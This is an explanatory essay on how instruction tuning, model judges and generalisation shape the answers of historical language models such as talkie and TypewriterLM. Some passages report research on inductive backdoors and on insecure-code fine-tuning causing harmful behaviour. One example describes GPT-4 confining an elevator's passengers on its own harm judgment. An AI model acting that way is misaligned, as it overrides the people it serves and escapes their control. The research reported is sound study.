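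Finally, they generated conversations between talkie and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them to fix minor flaws in how it converses.

The period sources used in the first stage keep out modern knowledge, but they also contain interpretations. A dictionary entry, for example, is a lexicographer's summary of how people use a word. The pretraining corpus might include thousands of sentences in which "vehicle" plainly means a cart or a carriage, and one dictionary that defines it as anything that conveys people or goods. That definition is one passage among many in pretraining, but once it becomes a tuning pair, the model is trained to give it as the answer.

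The later stages of training left talkie with modern habits. After preference training, an earlier version with seven billion parameters answered in listicles, the list-shaped articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. A listicle is easy to spot in a model of 1930, but a modern sense of "vehicle" stated in period prose would be much harder to notice.

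Willison (2026) says that the chat version "isn't entirely pure" for this reason, and notes that Mr. Chatterbox also depended on modern models for its training conversations. When he asked talkie to generate an SVG (a type of image file) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it treated the request as a question about history and made up an answer, saying that one "was generated in 1860" and describing how the bird sat on the saddle. The reply reads like an encyclopedia entry, one of the forms in talkie's tuning pairs, though a single reply can't show where the style came from.

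### What a model judge contributes

Levine and colleagues used a method called online direct preference optimization, in which a judge compares responses that the model has just produced. Let x be a prompt, y₊ the response the judge preferred and y₋ the one it rejected. In the standard form of the method, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

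Here π is the probability that the model now gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for a reference copy, usually saved before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference copy. The formula has no term for what the ordinance says, so the ordinance can affect training only through the judge's choice.

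A judge's slight preference can have a large effect on the model's answers. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer that bicycles are vehicles and that they are not, and the judge prefers the first answer in 60 percent of comparisons. The average loss is lowest when σ(…) equals 0.6, which multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model would call bicycles vehicles about 98 percent of the time. Training usually stops before it reaches this minimum, and the judge's preferences about bicycles would matter only if prompts of that kind came up.

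The rise in talkie's rating has a related limitation, because the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied both the training signal and the score. The rise shows that talkie's responses came closer to what this judge rates as following an instruction. It doesn't show whether they became more or less faithful to the text of 1930.

Judges can also apply one rule in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares responses against written principles and its choices become training data. Under a principle such as "minimize harm", a judge may count only physical harm in one comparison and include damage to someone's reputation in the next. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of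 Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger reported a lockdown during an epidemic, the model shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them under the same law, on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm.

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges. This would remove Claude's modern preferences, but the new judges would have their own, presumably for readings common in the print of the period.

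### TypewriterLM's word check

Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern language out of the responses. A program keeps a response only if every word in it appears in the source passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number must also appear in the passage. The program allows for scanning faults, such as two words run together, and for some changes of word ending.

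Luo and colleagues also started from responses and generated questions to fit them. For the small set, a model judge ranked candidate responses by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. Claude Opus wrote an instruction for each of the 1,000 best, and people reviewed the results for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. For the large set, the researchers fine-tuned TypewriterLM's base model on those 1,000 examples, then used it to write questions for a much larger collection of responses. They kept 287,860 pairs that a model judge rated as coherent.

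The check covers only the words in a response, not how they fit together. If a passage contains "Wellington defeated Napoleon at Waterloo", the response "Napoleon defeated Wellington at Waterloo" passes because every word appears in the passage. A reviewer or a model judge would probably catch this error because the battle is famous, but would be much less likely to catch the same swap in a sentence about two obscure clergymen. Luo and colleagues describe no step that compares the meaning of a response with that of its passage.

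The check would stop the response "The ordinance forbids bicycles", because the passage doesn't contain the word "bicycles". But it applies only to responses, not to the questions paired with them. Suppose the response "No vehicles in the park" is paired with the question "May I ride my bicycle in the park?" The response quotes the passage exactly, but pairing it with that question still teaches the model to interpret "vehicles" as including bicycles. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the small set, and a model trained on those questions wrote the ones for the large set.

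Luo and colleagues may have used modern models to help produce the responses too. They write that they constructed the responses directly from source documents, but they call the word check a "post-generation verifier" and don't name what generated the responses.

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, whose maker tuned it on responses that a modern model wrote freely. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers to 376 prompts. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set won 46.5 percent of comparisons, and the other version won 42 percent. Luo and colleagues call this competitive, but TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may hide some of the quality lost to the word check. GPT-4o-mini may also have favoured modern phrasing.

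They said they kept the small set small partly to limit drift away from the language of the corpus, but another of their measurements casts some doubt on whether it did. On descriptions of events before the cutoff, the base model's loss was 1.235 bits per byte of text. The loss was almost the same after tuning on the large set, at 1.227, but rose to 1.958 after tuning on the small set. Training went through the small set 15 times and the large set once, so repetition may explain the difference. The descriptions came from Wikipedia, so they are only a rough guide to how well the model still predicts old prose.

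Luo and colleagues also asked the version tuned on the small set for the meanings of nine words whose use changed with industrialisation. It defined a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive", and "gear" as a word that applies only to things used with locomotives and their cars. Each answer presents a railway sense as the whole meaning, although carts had had wheels for thousands of years. The corpus, the pairs or the wording of the question could have caused this. Asking the version tuned on the large set the same questions would help show which.

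### Scripture, law and medicine

To show that tuning pairs determined a model's reading of a contested passage, a researcher would have to train a model on the text, tune two copies, each on pairs that favour a different reading, and compare their answers. The studies of talkie, TypewriterLM and chatbots in court don't make that comparison for scripture, law or medicine, so they provide no well-documented case.

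TypewriterLM provides a partial example from religion. Luo and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues to the small set. Half came from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 and half from older texts in dialogue form, including catechisms. A catechism teaches a church's doctrine through questions and answers, so its format suits instruction tuning, but its answers favor that church's views. In the Church of England's catechism, the answer to how many sacraments Christ ordained begins "Two only". Catholic catechisms give seven, though both churches appeal to the same Bible. TypewriterLM was trained on these dialogues after it had learned from its corpus, so religious commentary did enter the model as example answers. But Luo and colleagues don't name the catechisms or report any test of the model on doctrine, and a few dialogues among 1,030 examples may have had no effect.

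In the legal cases, people prompted models but did not train them. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked general chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning, rather than a model trained on the policy or on one body of law. He reasoned that models trained on so much everyday text could predict how ordinary people use words.

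Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that reasoning on 138 insurance disputes, with 14 open models and GPT-4. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, some of which differed only in the order of "yes" and "no" or of two options. Slight changes in format could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' judgments correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans in an earlier study.

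These results matter for instruction tuning because every tuning pair also words its question in a particular way. Purushothama and colleagues add that chatbots probably draw more on what people write about language, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, than on how people use it. If talkie does the same, its definition of "vehicle" may be a poor guide to how people used the word in 1930, since its tuning pairs came partly from dictionaries.

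A proper test would take few resources, because Luo and colleagues have released their base model and their pairs, and they needed only one processor to tune the model on the small set. A researcher could write two sets of pairs that differ only in whether they treat a bicycle as a vehicle, tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and ask both copies about the ordinance.

### Whether builders can avoid interpreting

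Builders can reply that they have no neutral option. He et al. cite a maxim from legal scholarship that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". The ordinance doesn't mention lorries either, so a model could not tell a driver to keep a lorry out of the park without interpreting the rule. Hart held that a rule has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and someone has to judge where the core ends.

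This is a good defence of applying the ordinance, but it doesn't excuse misreporting its wording. A builder can write question-and-answer pairs that give the answer "The ordinance bans vehicles and does not mention bicycles". A cyclist at the gate will find a yes or a no more useful, so the builder can add a view, as long as the pair presents it as a view. Even "readers disagree about bicycles" needs a source. A corpus that contains only the ordinance records no disagreement, so that claim would also come from the builder.

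He and colleagues propose reducing ambiguity by rewriting a rule until a panel of model judges agrees on what it requires, or by giving the judges principles of interpretation like those courts use. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both methods made the judges significantly more consistent. Rewriting suits a developer who owns the rule, but the builders of a historical model can't amend the ordinance, because its wording is what they want the model to report. Greater consistency may not help them either, since the judges might agree only because they all assume that bicycles are vehicles.

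Disclosure helps people who investigate a model. When builders publish their pairs, as Luo and colleagues did, anyone can search them for "bicycle" and find out where a reading came from. A judge's preferences are harder to inspect because no file lists them, so investigators need to know which model was the judge. The chat version's short description on talkie-lm, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mentions a model judge without naming it. The full report names Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a sceptic can show that model both answers about bicycles and count how often it picks each. Disclosure doesn't change the chat model's answer, and a person who only uses the chat window may never see the documentation.

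Builders can also collect several labels for each training example and train the model on these different readings. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), describes research showing that people who label data often disagree because the material is ambiguous, and that models trained on a single "gold" label do poorly on such examples.

How much this helps depends on the form of the pairs. If half of them say only that the ordinance bans bicycles and half say only that it allows them, the model lowers its loss by giving each answer a probability of one half. Some users are then told that bicycles are banned and others that they are allowed, but none are told that the point is disputed. If the software always picks the most probable answer, a split of 51 to 49 gives every user the same unqualified answer. To train the model to set out both readings, the builders need pairs that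 do so, which means they must know the readings and decide which to include. Preference training can undo this. If the judge preferred a plain yes to the two-sided reply in 60 percent of comparisons, the calculation above would apply again, and the two-sided reply could become rare.

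## Extending the text's patterns to cases it does not cover

Tuning pairs about bicycles can change a model's answers about tricycles, even if no pair mentions a tricycle. This is generalisation, the use of regularities learned from some cases to handle others. Pretraining rewards it, because a model predicting a passage for the first time can rely only on patterns learned from other passages.

Generalisation can fill gaps within the range of the corpus or extend beyond it. Suppose a corpus gives the census population of England and Wales for 1861 (20.1 million) and 1881 (26.0 million), but lacks the volume for 1871. The midpoint of the two figures is about 23 million, close to the true figure of 22.7 million. Extending the same rate of growth to 1931 gives about 49 million, but the census that year counted only 40 million. Families had become much smaller by then, which nobody could have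 inferred from the two earlier figures.

The range of a corpus depends on its content as well as its cutoff date. A model with a cutoff of 1875 could correctly date the 1882 transit of Venus, because astronomers had already predicted it. A question about Bengali poetry of 1850 falls outside the range of an English corpus that never discusses it, even though the date is early enough. When a fact follows no pattern, as with a clergyman's birthday, the model can only generalise to a plausible date.

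Liu gives an example of a model continuing a list past the end of its training text. Chinese emperors named the periods of their reigns, and Liu prompted Lüshi-1840 with the Qing dynasty's reign names in order, up to Daoguang, a reign that began in 1821. The next name is Xianfeng, but that reign began in 1851, after the model's cutoff. The model continued with two names from the previous dynasty and then went back to the early Qing. It ranked the first character of "Xianfeng" 203rd among possible continuations. The model had learned that one reign name follows another in such lists, so it produced names of the right type in an impossible order.

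### True and false results from the same process

talkie's corpus ends in 1930, decades before the programming language Python existed. Levine and colleagues nevertheless tested whether models trained on such text could write Python after a few example functions in the prompt. One problem supplied a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f" and "x" wraps around to "c". The task was to write the function that decodes it. talkie repeated the line of code with a minus sign in place of a plus sign, which is correct.

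Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model could have learned this from the corpus, which includes arithmetic books that teach that subtraction undoes addition. But in their chart, they count a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works, and they don't report how many attempts at the cipher failed. A model with a 3 percent chance of making the right change on each try would succeed at least once in 100 tries about 95 percent of the time. The historical models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better.

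talkie's forecasts were much less successful. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its answer to whether a second world war was coming. The answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But talkie also warned of "inflammable materials" in Europe and named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy joined the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. Writers of the 1920s expressed both the hope and the fear, so the corpus probably supports each half of the reply. Anyone can run a decoding function and see whether it works, but in 1930 nobody could check the forecast.

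When asked about 2026, talkie described steamships that would link London and New York in ten days. This is a poor extrapolation even from 1930, because the fastest liners had been crossing the Atlantic in under five days since 1907. Ten days was a fast crossing in the 1850s, so older text in the corpus may have shaped the answer.

In an exchange a user posted online, talkie described computers as office workers who perform calculations, the normal meaning in its period. When the user asked about digital computers, talkie answered that these workers do their sums "by means of the fingers alone", mostly in private houses. "Digital" did mean "of the fingers", and a word placed before an occupation often names a branch of it, as in "consulting engineer". Each pattern is sound, but together they produced an occupation that probably never existed. Another user reported that the same questions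 sometimes brought answers about calculating machines and Charles Babbage, so this reply is only one sample of what talkie might produce.

The cipher solution and the finger-counting clerks both came from combining familiar patterns in a new way.

### How a regularity becomes a false rule

By the end of 1930, 29 men had finished serving as President of the United States, none for more than eight years. A corpus that ends in 1930 therefore supports the statement that no president had served longer, but not that no president could. The limit was a custom that began when George Washington retired after two terms, and the Constitution contained no such rule until 1951.

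Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a count like this into a forecast. It adds one to the number of cases that fit the pattern and two to the total, which gives a 30/31 chance, or about 97 percent, that the next president would also serve no more than eight years. Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, served four years, but his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, served twelve.

A forecaster could reasonably have given an exception a 3 percent chance. But a model that always outputs its most probable continuation would state the eight-year limit every time, without mentioning that chance. It can also write "none can" where the text supports only "none has". Pretraining does little to prevent this, because the loss on a sentence is the same whether the pattern comes from a law, a custom or a coincidence. The corpus contains the Constitution and the arguments over Theodore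 Roosevelt's attempt at a third term in 1912, but the model would have to draw an inference from them to avoid the error, and that inference can also fail.

An earlier version of talkie gave an answer that may involve a similar pattern. Some text from after 1930 had leaked into its corpus, and Levine and colleagues quote its reply that Franklin Roosevelt was president "from 1933 to 1937". He held office until his death in 1945. The leaked text may have been written during his first term, or the model may have filled in the usual four-year term. Levine and colleagues cite the reply as evidence of leakage and don't discuss the wrong end date.

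A rule can also become false when a condition is left out. Another user quoted output from talkie in which a current that can force its way through 100 ohms of resistance has a pressure of 100 volts, and one that can overcome 1,000 ohms has a pressure of 1,000 volts. Voltage equals current multiplied by resistance, so these figures are right only for a current of one ampere. Textbooks explain the volt as the pressure that drives one ampere through one ohm. Scaling up that explanation without the ampere would produce talkie's rule, although a single quotation isn't enough evidence that the rule arose this way.

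### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also measured how probable later events were according to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature, and calculated a score for each:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / number of bytes

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole description, and a byte is the storage used for one ordinary English letter. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. One of the same length that scores 1.3 is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times less probable. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets researchers compare models that split text differently.

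Levine and colleagues averaged the scores, which they call surprise, by decade. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One would expect this from a model whose corpus doesn't describe those events. But descriptions of later events also contain later words. Any sentence containing "transistor", a word coined in 1948, would probably score high whether it was true or false.

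When Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on HISTORY-EVENT, their own set of dated events, the scores of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed flat over time and fell slightly for recent decades. Later descriptions are therefore not harder for every model. The historical models' scores began to rise shortly before their cutoffs, which a sharp boundary in knowledge would not explain.

Liu's experiments help explain the early rise. He trained three smaller models of the same design on corpora that covered different periods, and tested them on imperial annals compiled in the twentieth century. Relative to a modern model, the model trained on the 1840 corpus showed 33 percent more surprise at events after 1840 than at events up to 1820. Adding later court records and some later books to the corpus cut the difference to 16 percent. The two models' scores diverged in the 1820s, when the added records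 begin. The test therefore tracks which years the sources cover, and Liu warns that the shape of such a curve can't be used to date a model.

A familiar style can also lower a model's surprise at a description. Liu's third corpus left out books from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. On events after 1840, surprise was 17 percent higher for the model trained on it than for the model trained on the 1840 corpus, though neither corpus was meant to cover those years. The annals are in Qing official prose, which is common in the 1840 corpus.

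Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this by training a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese alone and giving it three sets of 92 prompts. The first set described real events. The second described invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering a general to conquer the Arab Empire. The third attached an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and presenting the art of flying.

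| Prompts | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real events | 31.3 |
| Invented events | 74.7 |
| Real events with an invented act | 132.8 |
| Ordinary Classical Chinese prompts | 229 |

The model gave real events higher probabilities on average, which is some evidence that it had stored facts about history. But the scores for real and invented events overlapped a good deal. If they were normally distributed with the spread that Chen and colleagues report, the invented event would get a lower probability than the real one in only about 77 percent of pairs. The phrase "the art of flying" would also be unlikely in any account of an examination, so the model could give it a low probability without having stored anything about Su Shi.

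The last row of the table is the best reason not to treat low surprise as a sign of knowledge. Invented events were much less surprising than ordinary prompts because they used stock phrases about emperors, reign years and campaigns. Someone who accepted every statement with a perplexity below 100 would accept many invented events and reject much ordinary prose.

Chen and colleagues argue that creativity and hallucination are mathematically indistinguishable in models of this kind without some outside means of calibration. Their own averages weaken that claim, since the model's probabilities carried some information about which events were real. However, the difference in probability was probably too small to tell reliably whether an individual statement was true.

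### Why valid output and full coverage conflict

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a mathematical game to study whether a better learning method could keep the true extensions and drop the false ones. In the game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings that count as valid. An opponent secretly picks one language, K, from a known and possibly infinite list of candidates, then reveals its members one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must try to output a valid string that the opponent hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

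Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins this game for every such list. It may make mistakes at first, but after a finite number of steps all its outputs are valid. The result is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, for many lists, no algorithm can reliably work out which language is K. Together, the two results mean that producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language.

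An example with whole numbers, adapted from theirs, shows how this is possible and what the drawback is. The candidates are all sequences with equal steps, some with a starting point and others endless in both directions. Once the opponent has revealed 10 and 14, the algorithm can safely output 18, 22, 26 and so on, because every candidate that contains 10 and 14 also contains these numbers. If K is the set of all whole numbers, these outputs are valid but leave out most of K.

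More examples will narrow the steps, but they never determine what lies below the smallest number revealed so far. Suppose the opponent has revealed everything from 10 to 1,000. If the algorithm outputs 9 and K starts at 10, the output is invalid. If the algorithm never outputs a number below the smallest one revealed and K has no starting point, it always misses infinitely many valid numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their own algorithm may end up producing strings from an ever thinner part of K. They left open whether every algorithm has to sacrifice breadth in this way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a large class of them does. In their version, the examples are random draws from K instead of an opponent's choices. They require two things as the number of examples, n, grows:

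- Consistency: the probability that the generator can output anything invalid, or anything already in its training examples, goes to zero.
- Breadth: the probability that the generator can output every valid string outside its training examples goes to one.

They showed that no generator in this class can achieve both if the list of candidates makes identifying K impossible. The class contains every generator for which a program can check whether a given string is a possible output, including any generator that produces text one token at a time.

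The proof is by contradiction. If a generator achieved both, its possible outputs and its training examples would together make up exactly K. A program could then compare them with the candidate languages, string by string, and eventually identify K. But that is impossible for these lists, so no such generator exists. Most of the difficulty is in showing that identifying K is still impossible when the examples are random.

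Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the conflict under every formal definition of breadth that earlier work had considered.

Those definitions are strict, however. Kalavasis and colleagues tried allowing a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings, but this didn't help generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Requiring only a share of the language does help, since *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves that an algorithm can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover a positive fraction of K. Researchers are still studying how much breadth a generator must give up, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) examines this using two different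 measures of density.

The theorem is less informative about real models than it first appears. A generator fails the consistency test if it gives any probability to even one invalid string. Standard neural language models give some probability to every string, so they fail whether they err in one answer in a billion or one in two. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's result about facts that appear once, the theorem sets no minimum error rate. It also describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, but the supply of text from before 1913 is finite.

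The game also assumes that every example is valid and that validity never changes, and neither is true of a historical corpus. Finally, the algorithm sees no examples of invalid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it receives strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list of candidates. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply such labels.

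The builders of historical models would need feedback about truth for this. talkie's judge rated how well responses followed instructions, so a clear description of finger-counting clerks might have scored well even if it was false. To mark false statements about 1930, a judge would need detailed information about that year, and a modern judge might reject statements because they contradict later discoveries.

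### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can also extend a pattern far beyond the kind of examples it was trained on. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

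A likely explanation is that outdated bird names occur mostly in old books. Training that makes these names more probable can also make other features of those books more probable, including what they describe as new. Researchers can compare the model with a copy tuned on the same birds' current names to separate the effect of the names' age from the effect of tuning on birds at all. If only the model tuned on the old names mentions the telegraph, the age of the names is responsible.

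*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reviews other studies in which training on insecure computer code led to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, and training on true examples made models more accurate on new questions. Broad generalisation can therefore make a model either more or less truthful.

Earlier training affects how far the effects of later training spread. In experiments for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model first on a dataset with no special instruction in the prompt, then on a second dataset with a particular text before each prompt. The first round made the effects of the second spread more to prompts without that text, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. Since talkie went through three rounds of tuning after pretraining, builders of similar models have reason to test for side effects after each round.

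This evidence comes from adapted models, and probably only part of it applies to TypewriterLM. A modern general model has learned to write both like a Victorian and like someone living today, so a few hundred bird names may be enough to switch it from one style to the other. TypewriterLM has no twenty-first-century style, but it has learned from two centuries of English and could still shift between the styles of different periods.

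Tuning such a model on books from one decade might therefore shift its other answers towards that decade. The manuals used to tune talkie include one from 1859 and others from around 1900, and its ten-day steamship crossing would fit the earlier date, but its pretraining text could just as easily have produced that figure. The released base model never went through the tuning, so it can be used to check. If it gives ten days for the crossing as often as the chat version does, the manuals are probably not the cause.

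A more direct experiment would adapt the bird-name test to TypewriterLM. Researchers could tune one copy of its base model on bird names used in 1780 and another on those used in 1900, then ask both who is prime minister. If the copies named ministers from different centuries, a narrow set of examples would have changed their answers on an unrelated subject without adding any facts about politics.

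## Reasoning errors that better text would not prevent

A reasoning error is a false conclusion that a model draws even though its corpus contains every premise it needs and it can recall them all. For example, Queen Victoria was born in May 1819 and was crowned in June 1838, at the age of 19. A model might give both years correctly when a user asks for them one at a time, but answer "twenty-one" when the user asks how old she was at her coronation.

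The text is already correct, so correcting it would not help. The builders could add a sentence that gives Victoria's age, which the model could then recall instead of calculating, but it would still have to calculate William IV's age if a user asked for it.

Working out someone's age at an event can require the months as well as the years. Edward VII was born in November 1841 and crowned in August 1902. Subtracting the years gives 61, but he was 60 because his birthday was still three months away. If a model can state both months when asked, answering 61 is a reasoning error.

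A model that says Victoria was 21 at her coronation may have recalled the dates correctly but subtracted wrongly. No page in the corpus gives that age, so a text search could make the error look like an invented birth date. Asking the model separately for her birth date and the coronation date helps distinguish a subtraction error from a wrong date. These questions should follow the order of the text, because the reversal curse can prevent a model from retrieving a stored fact when a question reverses that order. A correct age doesn't show that the model subtracted correctly, since many biographies state her age and the model may have recalled it.

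Porwal and colleagues tried to separate recall from reasoning in their adapted Llama-2 model. They asked it whether a Lamini function and one from another product were both used for filtering data, and it said yes. They then asked whether the two functions had any similarities, and it said no. This looks like a reasoning error, but only one of the 39 names reached this test. The first question also states the fact it tests, so a model that tends to agree would pass without recalling anything.

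### Models that cannot represent the rule

Some models are too simple to follow a rule, however good their training text is. Kalai and colleagues prove this for the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from only the two words before it. They use two prompts, each of which comes up half the time:

- "She lost it and was completely out of", which should end "her mind".
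- "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end "his mind".

Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them identically. If it gives "her mind" probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first prompt and at least q after the second. Its average error rate over the two prompts is therefore at least ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever the value of q.

Their general theorem gives the same figure. When each prompt has exactly one valid answer:

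err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here C is the number of possible answers, or the smallest such number if it varies by prompt, and opt is the lowest error rate any model of the given kind could reach when used to sort valid answers from invalid ones. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is ½, so the error rate is at least ½. Unlike the bound for birthdays, this one has no calibration term, so it applies even if the model is overconfident.

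The same weakness would affect facts. "Victoria had her coronation at the age of" and "Edward VII had his coronation at the age of" both end in "age of", so a trigram model must complete them the same way. The window would have to be eight words long to include the "She" in the first example. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of TypewriterLM's, there are about 10³⁶ possible runs of eight words, and no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

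Nearly all modern language models are transformers, which can draw on thousands of earlier tokens and apply what they learn in one context to similar ones. However, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, or stages of calculation, and goes through them once for each token it produces. This limits how much it can work out before it has to output a token.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, and anyone can find it by reading the question.

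A language model receives words as tokens rather than letters. Its software might split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, each of which is an entry in the model's vocabulary. Nothing in the entry for "SEE" shows that it contains two Es. The model has to learn each token's spelling from its training text, which rarely spells words out. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on questions about a word's letters mainly to the model, but they add that such questions may also differ too much from the training text.

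Numbers can raise the same problem. If a vocabulary has a single token for 1838 and another for 1819, the tokens don't show that the years are 19 apart. If it splits one year as 18 and 38 and the other as 181 and 9, the digits don't line up for subtraction. Lüshi-1840 uses single characters as tokens, so it can count the characters in a line of verse more directly, but its tokens don't show the strokes and components inside each character. Better proofreading wouldn't fix these problems, but a different vocabulary might, and so might more text such as the spelling books used in Victorian schools.

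### Putting two facts together

Suppose one newspaper reports that the clergyman Thomas Hale married Anne Webb, and another reports that Anne Webb was born in Wells. To answer "Where was Hale's wife born?" directly, a model must retrieve her name and use it to retrieve the town, without writing the name down. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. The compositionality gap is how often a model fails to answer the combined question when it can answer the separate question about each fact.

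Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this by training small transformers from scratch on only true statements about an artificial world. The world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 basic facts, each linking one entity to another. The training data contained all the basic facts and many of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them, about seven for each basic fact. The models were tested on completing conclusions that the data left out.

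After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but had never scored above 9.2 percent on new conclusions. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on new conclusions approached 100 percent. Improvement this long after a model has memorised its data is called grokking. At the batch size they used, the improvement took roughly a thousand passes over the data.

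The paper attributes the delay in learning the rule to how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises everything holds about 314,000 facts and conclusions, while one that has learned the rule needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 80,000 items. The model memorises first because that is easier, but training also favours compact solutions and slowly moves it towards the rule. This happens faster when there are more conclusions per fact. At 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more data at the same ratio did not speed up learning in this way.

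Wang and colleagues had also set aside 5 percent of the basic facts, which appeared in training but never as part of a conclusion. The model never learned to combine these facts, even after two million steps. Its lower layers retrieved the first fact and its upper layers the second, and nothing in training had led it to store the set-aside facts in the upper layers.

This matters for people like Hale. If no text in the corpus draws a conclusion from Anne Webb's birthplace, a model might recall the marriage and the birthplace separately but fail to connect them. Conclusions about Victoria are common in print, so the model gets the most practice reasoning about facts for which readers need its help least.

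The model did better at comparing facts. In a second artificial world, it learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and had to output whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. It again needed very long training, but it also succeeded with facts that had appeared only on their own. It could look up both values side by side in the same layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. Calculating Victoria's age may be closer to this case, because her birth and her coronation are both facts about her. But subtraction has many possible results and the comparison task had only three, so the success may not carry over.

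### Two-step questions in larger models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) objected that such tiny models differ too much from the ones people use. They fine-tuned four general models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts in ordinary English, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 of these chains of two facts and wrote 30 versions of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data included a two-step question like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and they tested the models on the two-step questions.

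The models recalled the separate facts and mostly answered the test questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then tried to force the first fact into earlier layers than the second, and in another experiment trained the model's activations to represent the spouse. Neither helped. Changing where the facts came from did:

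| Source of the two facts | Two-step questions answered without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both made up, in separate training documents | chance level |
| Both made up, in the same training document | above zero |
| Both made up, supplied in the prompt | above zero |
| One made up, one known from pretraining | about 20% |

In the last row, the models had learned over 99 percent of the made-up facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. If they had combined every pair they had learned, they would have scored around 64 percent, so they correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which they had learned both facts.

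Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model stores a name in one form for output but needs another form to look up a further fact. They were surprised that a real second fact helped, and leave the reason to later research. The result for facts in the same document has a simpler explanation, because training on both together can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". In a historical corpus, a full biography of Hale would therefore be more useful than the same facts spread over several newspapers.

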